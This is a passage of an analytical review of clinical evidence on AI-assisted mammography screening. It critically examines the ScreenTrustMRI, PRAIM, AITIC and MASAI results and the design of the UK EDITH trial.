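Dividing the work between a radiologist and an AI cannot help a woman whose cancer both miss. A better model or a more careful reader might still find the cancer if the image contains a sign of it, but otherwise the programme needs information from another source.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) with a contrast agent is one such source, and dense tissue does not reduce its sensitivity as it does an X-ray's. *DENSE*, a Dutch randomised trial, offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts and a clear mammogram. Interval cancers were about half as common among women invited for MRI as among those not invited, and more than 80% less common among those who had the scan. Adding ultrasound to mammography can also help. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports that it raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% in J-START,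 a Japanese trial in women in their forties. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a small American study, describes 18 cancers that radiologists had missed in women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy markers. The AI had located 3 of them on the mammogram. MRI found 9, though only because those women were already having regular scans for high risk.

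MRI is expensive and trained staff are scarce, so a screening programme can't offer it to everyone. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, tested whether AI could choose the women who would benefit most. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the design and first results in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Their tool, AISmartDensity, combines three models. One estimates a woman's underlying risk, one estimates the chance that her tissue is hiding a tumour, and one looks for suspicious signs in the image. The tool therefore also estimates how far a clear mammogram can be trusted.

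The hospital invited 3,821 women who had a clear mammogram and a very high score, and 1,315 agreed. The researchers randomly assigned 663 to an offer of MRI and 652 to ordinary screening. Of those offered MRI, 559 had the scan, which led to further tests for 95 women and revealed 36 cancers. That is 64 per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 per 1,000 in DENSE. Most were invasive, with a median size of 13 mm, and 3 had spread to the lymph nodes.

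The main results appeared in *The Lancet* at the end of November 2026. Over 27 months, the researchers counted "early detection failures", meaning interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. In *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, Hall (2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women not offered MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 women offered it. In this trial, that is about 17 women compared with 3. Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000, compared with a fall of 4.1 in DENSE.

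This is a large effect, but the measure favours MRI. At least a quarter of the tumours that MRI revealed were 17 mm or larger, which is too many to be included in three failures, so tumours found by the extra scan seem not to count as failures, whatever their size. Finding them earlier probably still has some benefit. Preventing about 14 failures took 559 scans, or 40 for each, and the scans revealed 36 cancers. Some of the other cancers would presumably have been found while still small at the next mammogram, and a few might never have caused harm.

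The trial also doesn't show how many of the 36 cancers could be found only with MRI. The AI had given all these mammograms a high score, so a radiologist prompted by a safety net to look again might have seen some of the tumours. Salim and colleagues planned a study in which radiologists reread the high-scoring mammograms. If the radiologists find many of the tumours, part of the benefit would be available without MRI.

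Two-thirds of the invited women declined to take part, and everyone invited attended the same hospital. Members of the research team built the tool, which is not approved for clinical use. It is not yet known whether the earlier diagnoses save lives.

Even this scheme probably can't prevent most of the shared misses. Gudmundsson (2026), in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, reports that the tool rated 4,555 of 59,810 women with a clear mammogram as high-risk, and that the failure rate among low-risk women was just under 3 per 1,000. That is a ninth of the rate in the high-risk group without MRI, so the score clearly identifies women at higher risk. But if everyone else counts as low-risk, that group is twelve times as large and would have about 165 failures, compared with about 120 in the high-risk group. Offering MRI to every high-risk woman would prevent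 roughly a third of all failures, assuming that the others respond as the volunteers did. The researchers plan to add genetic information to the risk score, which might identify some of the women whose mammograms give no warning.

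## Decision referral in twelve German screening sites

Leibig and colleagues had to assume how radiologists would respond to the AI's answers. PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, observed 119 radiologists who used the same company's scheme in routine screening between July 2021 and February 2023. Radiologists found more cancers in double reading with the AI than without it, and recalled about as many women. But they chose when to use the AI, so the result depends on how well the researchers corrected for that choice.

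### The tag and the alert in daily use

The software scored every exam, but radiologists could see its output only in Vara's viewer, a program for looking at mammograms and filing reports. Two radiologists read each exam, and each chose whether to use this viewer or her usual one. An exam belongs to the AI group if at least one of them filed her report in Vara's viewer, and to the control group if neither did. The AI group has 260,739 women, 152,970 of whom had only one radiologist who used the AI. The control group has 201,079 women.

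Vara's viewer shows the "normal" tags in the list of exams waiting to be read. Radiologists still read every exam, spending a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on exams that the AI left unclassified.

The absence of a tag also gives radiologists information. Across both groups, they found 45 cancers in 262,055 tagged exams (about 1 in 5,800) and 2,836 in 199,763 untagged exams (about 1 in 70). Cancer is therefore about 80 times as likely in an untagged exam as in a tagged one, even though the AI gives no assessment of most untagged exams.

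A safety-net alert, when one appears, comes with a mark on the suspicious area. Safety-net exams took a median of 99 seconds.

### Detection, recall and the choice of viewer

Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

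These figures come from a statistical model. In the raw data, detection was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and recall was 44.5 and 38.4. Before correction, the AI group's advantage in detection was smaller, and its recall rate was clearly higher than the control group's.

The raw comparison is misleading because radiologists could see the tag before they chose a viewer. Some read all the tagged exams in Vara's viewer, which has a separate tab for going through them quickly, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One reason for switching was that radiologists' marks on the images display properly at a consensus conference only if everyone used the same viewer. Another was that Vara's viewer could not at first enlarge all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of exams in the AI group had the tag, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The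 control group therefore had a larger share of exams likely to show cancer, which biased the raw detection figures against the AI group.

Eisemann and colleagues learned of this habit during data collection and abandoned their original analysis plan. They tried several statistical methods on simulated data and chose the only one that removed the bias and could still detect a real effect. This method, overlap weighting, first estimates the probability that an exam would end up in the AI group, given who read it and whether it had the tag. It then weights each exam in the AI group by its probability of being in the control group, and each control exam by its probability of being in the AI group.

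Suppose a pair of radiologists uses Vara's viewer for 80 of 100 tagged exams and 40 of 100 untagged ones. Each tagged exam gets a weight of 0.2 in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group, so the weights of the tagged exams total 16 in each group. Each untagged exam gets 0.6 in the AI group and 0.4 in the control group, for a total of 24 in each. After weighting, the two groups have the same mix of exams from this pair. Pairs that always or never used the AI have almost no effect on the result, which depends mainly on the 325 of 547 radiologist combinations that appear in both groups.

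The published counts also make it possible to correct for the tag alone, which shows how much each part of the correction matters.

| Correction | Cancers per 1,000, AI and control | Recalls per 1,000, AI and control |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 and 6.0 (+8%) | 44.5 and 38.4 (+16%) |
| For the tag only | 6.9 and 5.6 (+23%) | 46.6 and 36.4 (+28%) |
| For the tag and the readers (the study's main result) | 6.7 and 5.7 (+17.6%) | 37.4 and 38.3 (−2.5%) |

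Every row shows a gain in detection, but the finding on recall depends on whether the analysis corrects for differences between readers. Correcting for the tag makes the AI group's recall rate look worse, because its radiologists recalled more women from both tagged and untagged exams. The correction for readers can remove this excess only if the teams that used the AI most would have recalled more women even without it. That is plausible, since radiologists differ in how readily they recall women. Part of the shift may also come from the weighting, which gives the most influence to teams that used both viewers often.

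To check the result, the researchers corrected for each radiologist separately, rather than for each combination, and found a 19.0% rise in detection and a 1.5% fall in recall. Adding the woman's age, breast density, screening round and whether a third radiologist supervised left the rise in detection at 17.6%. When they repeated the analysis with a sham intervention in place of the AI, which should have no effect, the apparent effect on detection shrank to 0.8%.

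The study is observational, so these checks can't justify the researchers' conclusion that their findings are unbiased. The method assumes that, among exams with the same readers and the same tag, the choice of viewer was unrelated to how suspicious the exam was. The scores give some reason to doubt this. Among untagged exams, 3.7% in the AI group scored above the upper cut-off, compared with 3.3% in the control group. The scores don't depend on the viewer, so the AI group's untagged exams were slightly more suspicious to begin with, which could inflate its detection rate. The weighting removes this imbalance if it reflects differences between teams, but the published totals don't show whether it does.

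Another flaw probably biases the results against the AI. A radiologist who switched to her usual viewer because an exam had no tag already knew that the AI had not cleared it. Radiologists therefore read some control exams with a little help from the AI, which would tend to shrink the difference between the groups.

Three of the study's fourteen authors worked for Vara. The researchers have released the anonymised data and their code, so others can test different corrections.

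### Who corrected whom

In the AI group, the software and the radiologists could each correct the other.

| Disagreement | Exams | Pursued further | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI tags the exam normal, radiologists may disagree | 154,891 | 8,032 | 1,905 | 20 |
| Radiologist calls the exam normal, AI shows an alert | 2,233 | 1,077 | 541 | 204 |

The AI scored 3,959 exams above the upper cut-off, but no alert appeared for 1,726 of them because the radiologist had already found the exam suspicious. Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts they saw. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of all the cancers in the AI group. They also led to 337 recalls of women without a cancer diagnosis, or 1.3 per 1,000 women screened. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 15% of all recalled women.

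The figure of 204 is best read as an upper limit on the number of extra cancers found because of the alerts. Eisemann and colleagues write that the programme would have missed all of these cancers without the alerts, but an alert counts as accepted when one radiologist changes her assessment. A second radiologist also read each exam and may have found it suspicious without help. In the earlier simulation, the second reader had found every cancer that the safety net recovered.

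Even at that limit, the alerts added 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women, slightly less than the estimated gain of 1.0 but well within its margin of error (0.3 to 1.7). If the difference is real, radiologists may have found further cancers by looking more closely at untagged exams.

Radiologists corrected the AI far less productively. They recalled 1,905 women whose exams the AI had tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers, or about 94 false alarms per cancer, compared with about 6 across the whole study. A programme that keeps roughly to its usual standard for recalls would do better to accept the AI's answer on the tagged exams, which is the condition for letting the AI decide them. The 20 cancers were 1.2% of those found in the AI group.

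Seeing the tag may have made radiologists less likely to find a cancer. They found about one cancer per 7,700 tagged exams in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. But so few cancers were found that chance could explain the difference, and a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged exam may have moved it to her usual viewer.

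The researchers suggest that the tag could also reduce false alarms, by making radiologists less inclined to recall a woman whose exam the AI has cleared. In the raw counts, however, radiologists recalled more women per 1,000 tagged exams in the AI group (12.3) than in the control group (10.8), though differences between teams may hide an effect.

Nobody yet knows what happened to the women whose 1,156 alerts the radiologists rejected. The programme did not recall another 536 women after a radiologist had accepted the alert, so it recalled fewer than a quarter of all the women with alerts. Some of those not recalled probably had cancer. If 5% of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, for example, radiologists would have dismissed 58 correct warnings.

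In the simulation, the safety net raised a single reader's sensitivity if she accepted at least a third to a half of the alerts on cancers she had missed. The radiologists in PRAIM very likely accepted at least half of such alerts. If they had accepted fewer, more than 204 of the 1,156 alerts they rejected, or about 18%, would have been cancers. Since 19% of the accepted alerts were cancers, the radiologists would have to have chosen almost at random.

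PRAIM cannot show whether the combined system beats the AI alone, because the software gave no answer on about two-fifths of the exams and the researchers did not calculate how it would have performed with a single cut-off.

### What if nobody had read the tagged exams?

Radiologists saved some time on tagged exams in PRAIM, but a programme would save much more if nobody read them. Eisemann and colleagues estimated the effect by treating every tagged exam in the AI group as normal, which removed all the consensus conferences, recalls and cancer detections that had come from those exams. They changed nothing else and compared the result with the control group.

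| Per 1,000 women | Control group | AI group, all exams read | AI group, tagged exams unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Consensus conferences | 111.1 | 112.7 | 89.5 |
| Recalls | 38.3 | 37.4 | 32.6 |
| Biopsies | 9.6 | 10.4 | 10.1 |

Radiologists would have read 56.7% fewer exams. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recall 15.0% lower.

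Almost all of the 16.7% comes from the main result of 17.6%, so it is not separate evidence that the AI helps. Like the main result, it is reliable only if the weighting properly corrects for the choice of viewer. The calculation adds an estimate of the small loss from leaving tagged exams unread, which doesn't depend on the weighting because it follows from the 20 cancers. The loss was similarly small in the Norwegian data.

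The calculation holds in practice only if radiologists would judge the remaining exams exactly as they did in the study. If a higher share of cancers in the queue made them more likely to recall women, recalls would fall by less than 15%. The assumption is easier to accept because some radiologists in PRAIM read the tagged exams in one batch, separately from the rest. They had therefore already read the remaining exams as a separate queue, though they still knew that they or a colleague would look at every exam.

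Leaving the tagged exams unread would save a little under half of radiologists' reading time. This is smaller than the share of exams saved, because radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged exam and 67 on any other. Vara's *PRAIM*, the company's summary of the study, reports that radiologists spent 43% less time on tagged exams. That figure compares tagged exams with untagged ones, many of which would take longer to read even without tagging. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so the study doesn't show how much time the tag itself saved.

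Opinions differ on how far the calculation justifies changing practice. According to Inside Precision Medicine, the lead investigator, Alexander Katalinic of the University of Lübeck, said it should be possible to replace at least one of the two readers with AI, though perhaps only for exams tagged normal. In its summary, Vara calls leaving those exams unread "a practical path forward".

When Vara (2026) announced its European certification for this use, it described PRAIM as an important part of the evidence. But Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* that the study tested a different way of using the software. In PRAIM, the AI never made the final decision on any exam. The company also updated the software ten times during the study, including three changes to the AI models, so the results don't describe one fixed product.

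Vara says a monitoring system made the certification possible. The system sets the cut-off for each site, monitors changes in the X-ray equipment and in daily performance, and returns the site to full human reading if anything moves outside set limits. This should catch a sudden fault, such as a new machine whose images shift all the scores. The system cannot promptly count the cancers in unread exams, because they are discovered only later.

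### In-situ cancers and the missing follow-up

More than half of the extra cancers in the AI group were in situ. Detection of in-situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Some in-situ cancers would never spread or cause symptoms. Finding one of these is overdiagnosis, and the woman may have surgery and radiotherapy without benefit.

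Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that some of the extra in-situ cancers would otherwise have been found later as invasive cancers, either between screens or at the next round. If so, those women benefited from an earlier diagnosis. Researchers cannot tell these cancers from the harmless ones using PRAIM's data.

The alerts explain only part of the increase in detected in-situ cancers. Radiologists found 61 of these cancers after an alert, or 0.2 per 1,000 women, compared with an estimated rise of 0.6 per 1,000. They may have found the others because they paid more attention to exams without the tag, or the weighting may have left some difference between the groups. Most of the cancers found after an alert, 142 of the 204, were invasive.

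The results by tumour grade are less encouraging. Grade describes how abnormal the cancer cells look, and grade 3 tumours tend to grow fastest. Detection of grade 1 invasive cancers rose from 0.9 to 1.2 per 1,000, but detection of grade 3 cancers fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The fall is barely statistically significant, and it may be due to chance because the researchers compared many subgroups. If the fall is real, the extra cancers found by screening with AI were mainly slow-growing, and it missed more of the cancers that are most important to find.

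Interval cancers would help to settle these questions, but PRAIM has no data on them. The researchers followed women for at least 200 days, long enough to record the diagnoses that resulted from screening. They could therefore report how many cancers were found in each group, but not what share of all cancers that was. A higher detection rate is much better news if interval cancers later fall. The MASAI trial did count interval cancers, and HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, but MASAI used AI differently from PRAIM.

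Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years. The third year ended in February 2026 for the last women screened, but no follow-up results seem to have appeared by early December. Results for the women whose alerts the radiologists rejected will be especially informative, because nobody treated what the AI had marked. If many of these women later developed invasive cancer at the marked spot, the radiologists were dismissing useful warnings. If very few did, the rejections mostly spared healthy women a recall, and some of the cancers found through accepted alerts may have been harmless.

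## Trials that cut or drop human reading of low-risk mammograms

In PRAIM, radiologists still read every exam that the AI had tagged normal, so the saving from leaving those exams unread was hypothetical. A trial in Córdoba, Spain, left low-risk exams unread in its AI arm. MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial, used a more cautious design in which at least one person read every exam. Both trials found more cancers than ordinary double reading with far fewer readings, although filtering out low-risk exams can, by itself, only cause cancers to be missed.

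### Low-risk exams that nobody reads

Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the Spanish trial, AITIC, in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 31,301 women aged 50 to 71 took part, and that the screening unit assessed each woman's exam in two ways. In the standard arm, two radiologists read the exam without AI. In the AI arm, the software Transpara first scored it from 1 to 10. Exams that scored 7 or lower counted as normal, and no radiologist looked at them. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 8 or higher, with the AI's help.

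| | Double reading without AI | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI cleared 19,917 exams, which cut the radiologists' readings by 63.6%. Cancer detection and recalls both rose by 15%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a relative rise in recalls of at most 5%, so the AI arm failed that test. The percentages imply about 220 extra recalls for 30 extra cancers detected.

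The AI arm found 10.1% more invasive cancers (16 more women) and 35% more in-situ cancers (14 more women). The extra in-situ cancers are nearly half of the gain, and they raise the same question of overdiagnosis as in PRAIM.

### Eleven cancers in the unread exams

Because both arms assessed the same women, the researchers could see which cancers each arm found. Both arms found the same 174 cancers, only the AI arm found another 54, and only ordinary double reading found another 24. Of those 24 cancers, 11 were in exams that the AI had cleared. Radiologists in the AI arm had read the other 13 exams with the AI's help and passed them as normal.

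The 11 cancers that the filter misses make up 5.6% of those that double reading found, though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Most of them were subtle. The unread exams probably also contained cancers that double reading missed, as in Norway, but those misses aren't due to the filter.

The downside differed greatly between the two kinds of X-ray in the trial. The table combines the published counts with approximate figures calculated from the published rates.

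| | Ordinary mammography | Tomosynthesis | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 17,333 | 13,968 | 31,301 |
| Exams left unread | about 10,770 | about 9,150 | 19,917 |
| Cancers lost in unread exams | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Net gain from reading the other exams | about 30 | about 11 | 41 |
| Overall change in cancers found | about +28 | about +2 | +30 |
| Overall change in recalls | about +225 | close to 0 | about +220 |

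On ordinary mammograms, the filter caused almost no loss of detection, and overall detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000, but these exams also accounted for all the extra recalls. On tomosynthesis, detection and recall hardly changed. The steady detection rate there seems to combine a real gain among the exams that radiologists read with a nearly equal loss among those they didn't.

For ordinary mammograms, the filter missed about 1 cancer per 5,400 unread exams, close to Norway's rate of 1 in 6,700. For tomosynthesis, it missed about 1 per 1,000. The counts are small, but a gap this wide would be unusual by chance. Tomosynthesis produces layered images, which may let radiologists see faint tumours that the software still scores low, though the counts alone can't confirm this.

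Other research on tomosynthesis had been more encouraging. AuntMinnie reported that a simulation led by José Luis Raya-Povedano at the same hospital suggested AI could spare radiologists more than 70% of exams of either kind without reducing sensitivity. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026), a commentary in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, discusses a study by Moshina and colleagues of 30,724 Norwegian tomosynthesis exams. If only the high-risk exams had gone to a radiologist, human reading would have fallen by about 70% and the programme would have missed 2.7% of its screen-detected cancers. In Córdoba, double reading found 198 cancers on both kinds of image together, so the nine lost cancers must be more than 4.5% of those it found on tomosynthesis.

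### One reader instead of two in Sweden

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the main screening results of MASAI in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to AI-supported screening or to double reading without AI. They used the same version of Transpara as the Spanish trial but a different reading rule. One radiologist read each exam with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each exam with a score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison of two versions of the software. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images for the radiologists, according to Lund University's account of the trial.

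| | AI-supported, 53,043 women | Double reading, 52,872 women |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, a rise of 29% (confidence interval 9% to 51%), and AI reduced the number of readings by 44.2%. The review *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it. That difference could still have been due to chance.

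In the full trial, 83 more recalls came with 76 more cancers detected and only 7 more false alarms. In Córdoba, about 220 more recalls came with only 30 more cancers detected. The Swedish sites recall about 2% of women, compared with nearly 5% in Córdoba, so they may have had more cancers left to find among women whom radiologists had narrowly decided not to recall.

Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, but they did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, notes that the reduction was not significant but still treats the trial as confirming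 the role of AI-supported reading. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48), though Gommers and colleagues offer these counts only as description.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but finding more cancers at screening raises sensitivity even if the number of interval cancers stays the same. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Roughly two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, which may include cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

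The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Chance may explain part of the difference. Apart from that, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have come to light at the next screen, later, or never. The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76, 53 were invasive, and most of these were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. About half of the 23 extra in-situ cancers were high-grade, the kind most likely to become invasive, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade. This pattern is better than in PRAIM, where detection of the fastest-growing invasive tumours may have fallen. Counting the cancers at each group's next screen would help show how many the AI group had found earlier.

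### Why fewer readings found more cancers

In both trials, the AI determined how many people read each exam, and the radiologists also saw its marks and risk scores while they read. These could lead them to notice a spot they would have overlooked, or to recall a woman they were unsure about.

The radiologists' queue had also changed. In Córdoba, about 1 in 47 of the exams they read in the AI arm contained a cancer found in either arm, compared with 1 in 124 of all exams. They knew that the AI had declined to clear each of these exams, and they had about a third as many to read. Any of these differences could make them look harder or recall patients more readily.

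The paired design separates the filter's effect from the effect of everything that happened afterwards. The filter lost 11 cancers. Among the exams that went to radiologists, the AI arm found 54 cancers that ordinary double reading missed, and missed 13 that double reading found, a net gain of 41. Any two pairs of radiologists will miss different cancers, but a split of 54 to 13 is too uneven to be explained by variation between readers alone.

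The trial cannot show how many of those 41 cancers were found because of the AI's marks, its scores, the higher share of cancers in the queue or a greater willingness to recall, because all four changed together. The rise in recalls on ordinary mammograms suggests that willingness played a part, and the true increase was probably larger than it looks, because the filter must also have removed some false alarms. Yet the extra recalls led to cancer about as often as the others did. If the radiologists had only lowered their standard for recall, the additional women would probably have had cancer less often, so the AI seems to have helped them choose whom to recall. A direct test would need another pair of radiologists to read the same 11,384 exams without marks or scores.

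The Córdoba radiologists also already had experience with the software. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) covers the same unit's use of AI to support double reading from March 2021 to March 2022, the month the trial began. Radiologists with a year's practice may use the AI's marks better than beginners would. They may also have carried habits from that year into the standard arm.

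MASAI compares two complete ways of working, so it cannot show how many cancers a second radiologist would have found in the exams that only one person read. A rough estimate suggests that the number was small. In Norway, 12.9% of screen-detected cancers scored below 10 on this version of the software, and in the German simulation a single reader missed 12.8% of the cancers that double reading found. If both figures applied in Sweden, dropping the second reader for low scores would miss between 1% and 2% of the cancers that double reading finds, or somewhat more if low-scoring cancers are also harder for people to detect. The observed 29% rise in cancers found must then come almost entirely from how radiologists read with the AI's help, apart from chance differences between the two groups of women. It is unlikely that radiologists just became more willing to recall women, because false alarms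 barely increased.

The researchers could learn more by running the software on the control group's mammograms and counting how many of the 262 cancers had low scores, and how many of those only one of the two readers had noticed.

MASAI can provide a separate interval-cancer rate for each of its groups. Each Swedish woman was screened in only one way, so a cancer that her group's process missed could later appear as an interval cancer. In the Spanish trial, in Córdoba, doctors could diagnose a cancer that either arm found, so it would never appear later as an interval cancer that the other arm had missed. Even long follow-up of the Spanish women therefore cannot give a separate rate for each arm.

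Earlier research somewhat supports the idea that the gains came from changes in reading. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of triage and found that detection was almost the same as with double reading, with a ratio of 1.02 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07). Their review includes retrospective studies, such as the German simulation, which cannot measure any benefit from reading with the AI's marks.

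### For and against leaving exams unread

The best argument for leaving low-risk exams unread is that reading them finds so few cancers. In Córdoba, double reading of exams that the AI had cleared took 39,834 readings and found 11 cancers, or about one per 3,600 readings. Radiologists in the AI arm found one per 100 readings. Yao and Chae add that the number of exams keeps rising as programmes invite more age groups. A programme without enough readers may face long delays for everyone, which also harms women with cancer.

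In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto quotes the Spanish researchers as concluding that the trial shows a partly automated workflow is feasible. That conclusion is fair, but the trial doesn't show that the filter itself improves screening, because the whole gain came from the exams that people read. If radiologists had also read the low-scoring exams and found the same 11 cancers, the AI arm would have had 239 detected cancers instead of 228. Compared with AI-supported reading of every exam, then, the filter saves a great deal of work but misses some cancers. A programme deciding whether to leave exams unread should consider this comparison as well as the one with its current double reading.

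A middle course is to have one radiologist read each low-risk exam and two read the rest. In Córdoba, this would have cut the workload by 32%, half the actual saving. It is unknown how many of the 11 cancers a single reader would have found, but most were subtle, so she might have missed several. The commentary also covers another way to keep one human reading. In a French study by Tourasse and colleagues, AI checked mammograms that people had already classed as normal or benign.

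Leaving exams unread also removes any protection against the AI's confident errors. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Shows Potential in Breast Cancer Screening Programs* shows the mammograms of a 60-year-old woman whose invasive cancer was found at screening, although an AI system had scored the exam 1 out of 10. Lowering the cut-off for human reading from 7 to 5 or 3 would still have left her exam unread. Such cases are rare, but a programme would discover the missed cancers only when they appeared later.

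Better software should make it safer to clear low-scoring exams. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, the share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% in version 1.7, which both trials used, to 93.5% in version 2.1. The share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%. The newer version is thus better at recognising the cancers that radiologists already find, but no better at flagging those they miss. The researchers note that several AI systems reach nearly the same overall accuracy on Norwegian exams, and suggest there may be a plateau. If so, further gains in detection will have to come from how programmes combine AI with radiologists.

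The case for leaving low-risk exams unread is already fairly strong for ordinary mammograms. In Córdoba, 2 cancers were missed in nearly 11,000 unread exams, and the rates in Norway and in PRAIM were similarly low. The main objection is the rise in recalls, which a programme might reduce by changing how radiologists use the AI's marks. For tomosynthesis, the Spanish results are evidence against leaving exams unread, at least with that version of the software and that cut-off. The evidence for both types of exam still comes from too few places. Only one screening unit took part in the trial, and no randomised trial has yet measured interval cancers in a programme where nobody reads the low-risk exams.

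### What Britain's EDITH trial will test

EDITH will not fill that gap, because at least one person will read every mammogram. The trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 (Zhang, 2026, Xinhua) and will invite nearly 700,000 women (*NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026, The Cancer Letter).

The trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arms:

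- In the control arm, two human experts read each exam without AI.
- In the second-reader arm, one expert reads the exam and the AI then looks for cancers she may have missed.
- In the triage arm, the AI scores the exam first. One expert reads it if the score is low and two read it if the score is high, and all of them can see the AI's result. Exams with a very high score always go to arbitration, where one or more further experts make the final decision.

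The triage arm resembles MASAI, with automatic arbitration as a safeguard. About 30 centres will each use all three arms, with the arm chosen at random for each clinic day. Unlike in PRAIM, radiologists therefore can't choose which exams to read with AI. Each centre will also be randomly assigned an approved AI product, so the results should depend less on a single company's software. According to the University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), two experts will read each exam during a start-up phase at each centre and may also consider the AI's result, which gives them time to get used to the AI.

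EDITH will have about 220,000 women in each arm, roughly four times as many as MASAI. Its researchers regard one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI's early results, and will accept at most 2 extra recalls per 1,000. Recalls rose by 1.5 per 1,000 in MASAI, within that limit, but by about 7 per 1,000 in Córdoba.

The two AI arms could also help to explain the gains in the earlier trials. In the second-reader arm, the expert forms her first opinion before the AI checks for anything she missed, while in the triage arm she knows the AI's result from the start. A difference between these arms might show how much the AI's output changes the way people read, but it would not isolate that effect, because the arms also differ in how many people read each exam. The main analysis also compares each AI arm only with the control arm. The researchers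 plan to study readers' behaviour, including how long they spend on exams and how many they read in one sitting.

The main results will come after recruitment ends, which the registry lists as November 2028. Results on interval cancers will take at least three more years. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

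EDITH could still give a better estimate of how many cancers a filter misses. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the competing AI systems on stored mammograms. If these include the control arm's exams, they can count the cancers that double reading found in exams an AI would have cleared. At the Córdoba rate for standard two-dimensional mammograms, 220,000 women would have about 25 such cancers, enough for a much firmer estimate than the 2 in Spain. The count would not cover tomosynthesis, which accounted for 9 of the 11 cancers the Spanish filter missed, because EDITH's AI will read only two-dimensional mammograms.

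## How seeing the AI's answer changes a reader's errors

The two AI arms of the EDITH trial differ partly in when the expert learns the AI's result. The timing matters because a reader who has seen the AI's answer can adopt its mistakes. How often people and AI err on the same cases therefore depends on the programme's workflow as well as on how hard the cases are.

In the bowel study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, the AI made 2,865 errors. The endoscopists were also wrong on 1,371 of these before they saw the AI's answers and on 1,666 afterwards, and the error correlation φ rose from 0.36 to 0.59. Yet their total number of errors fell from 2,449 to 2,090, because they adopted more of the AI's correct answers than of its mistakes. Correlation can therefore rise while decisions improve, but people then catch fewer of the AI's errors, here 42% instead of 52%.

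### Second readers who saw the first reader's marks

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested how radiologists respond to marks made on a mammogram by another radiologist or an AI system. They used exams of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening. Five radiologists and a commercial AI system acted as first readers and marked suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then read every exam once, with one first reader's marks on the images. They could accept, remove or add marks, and their decision was final.

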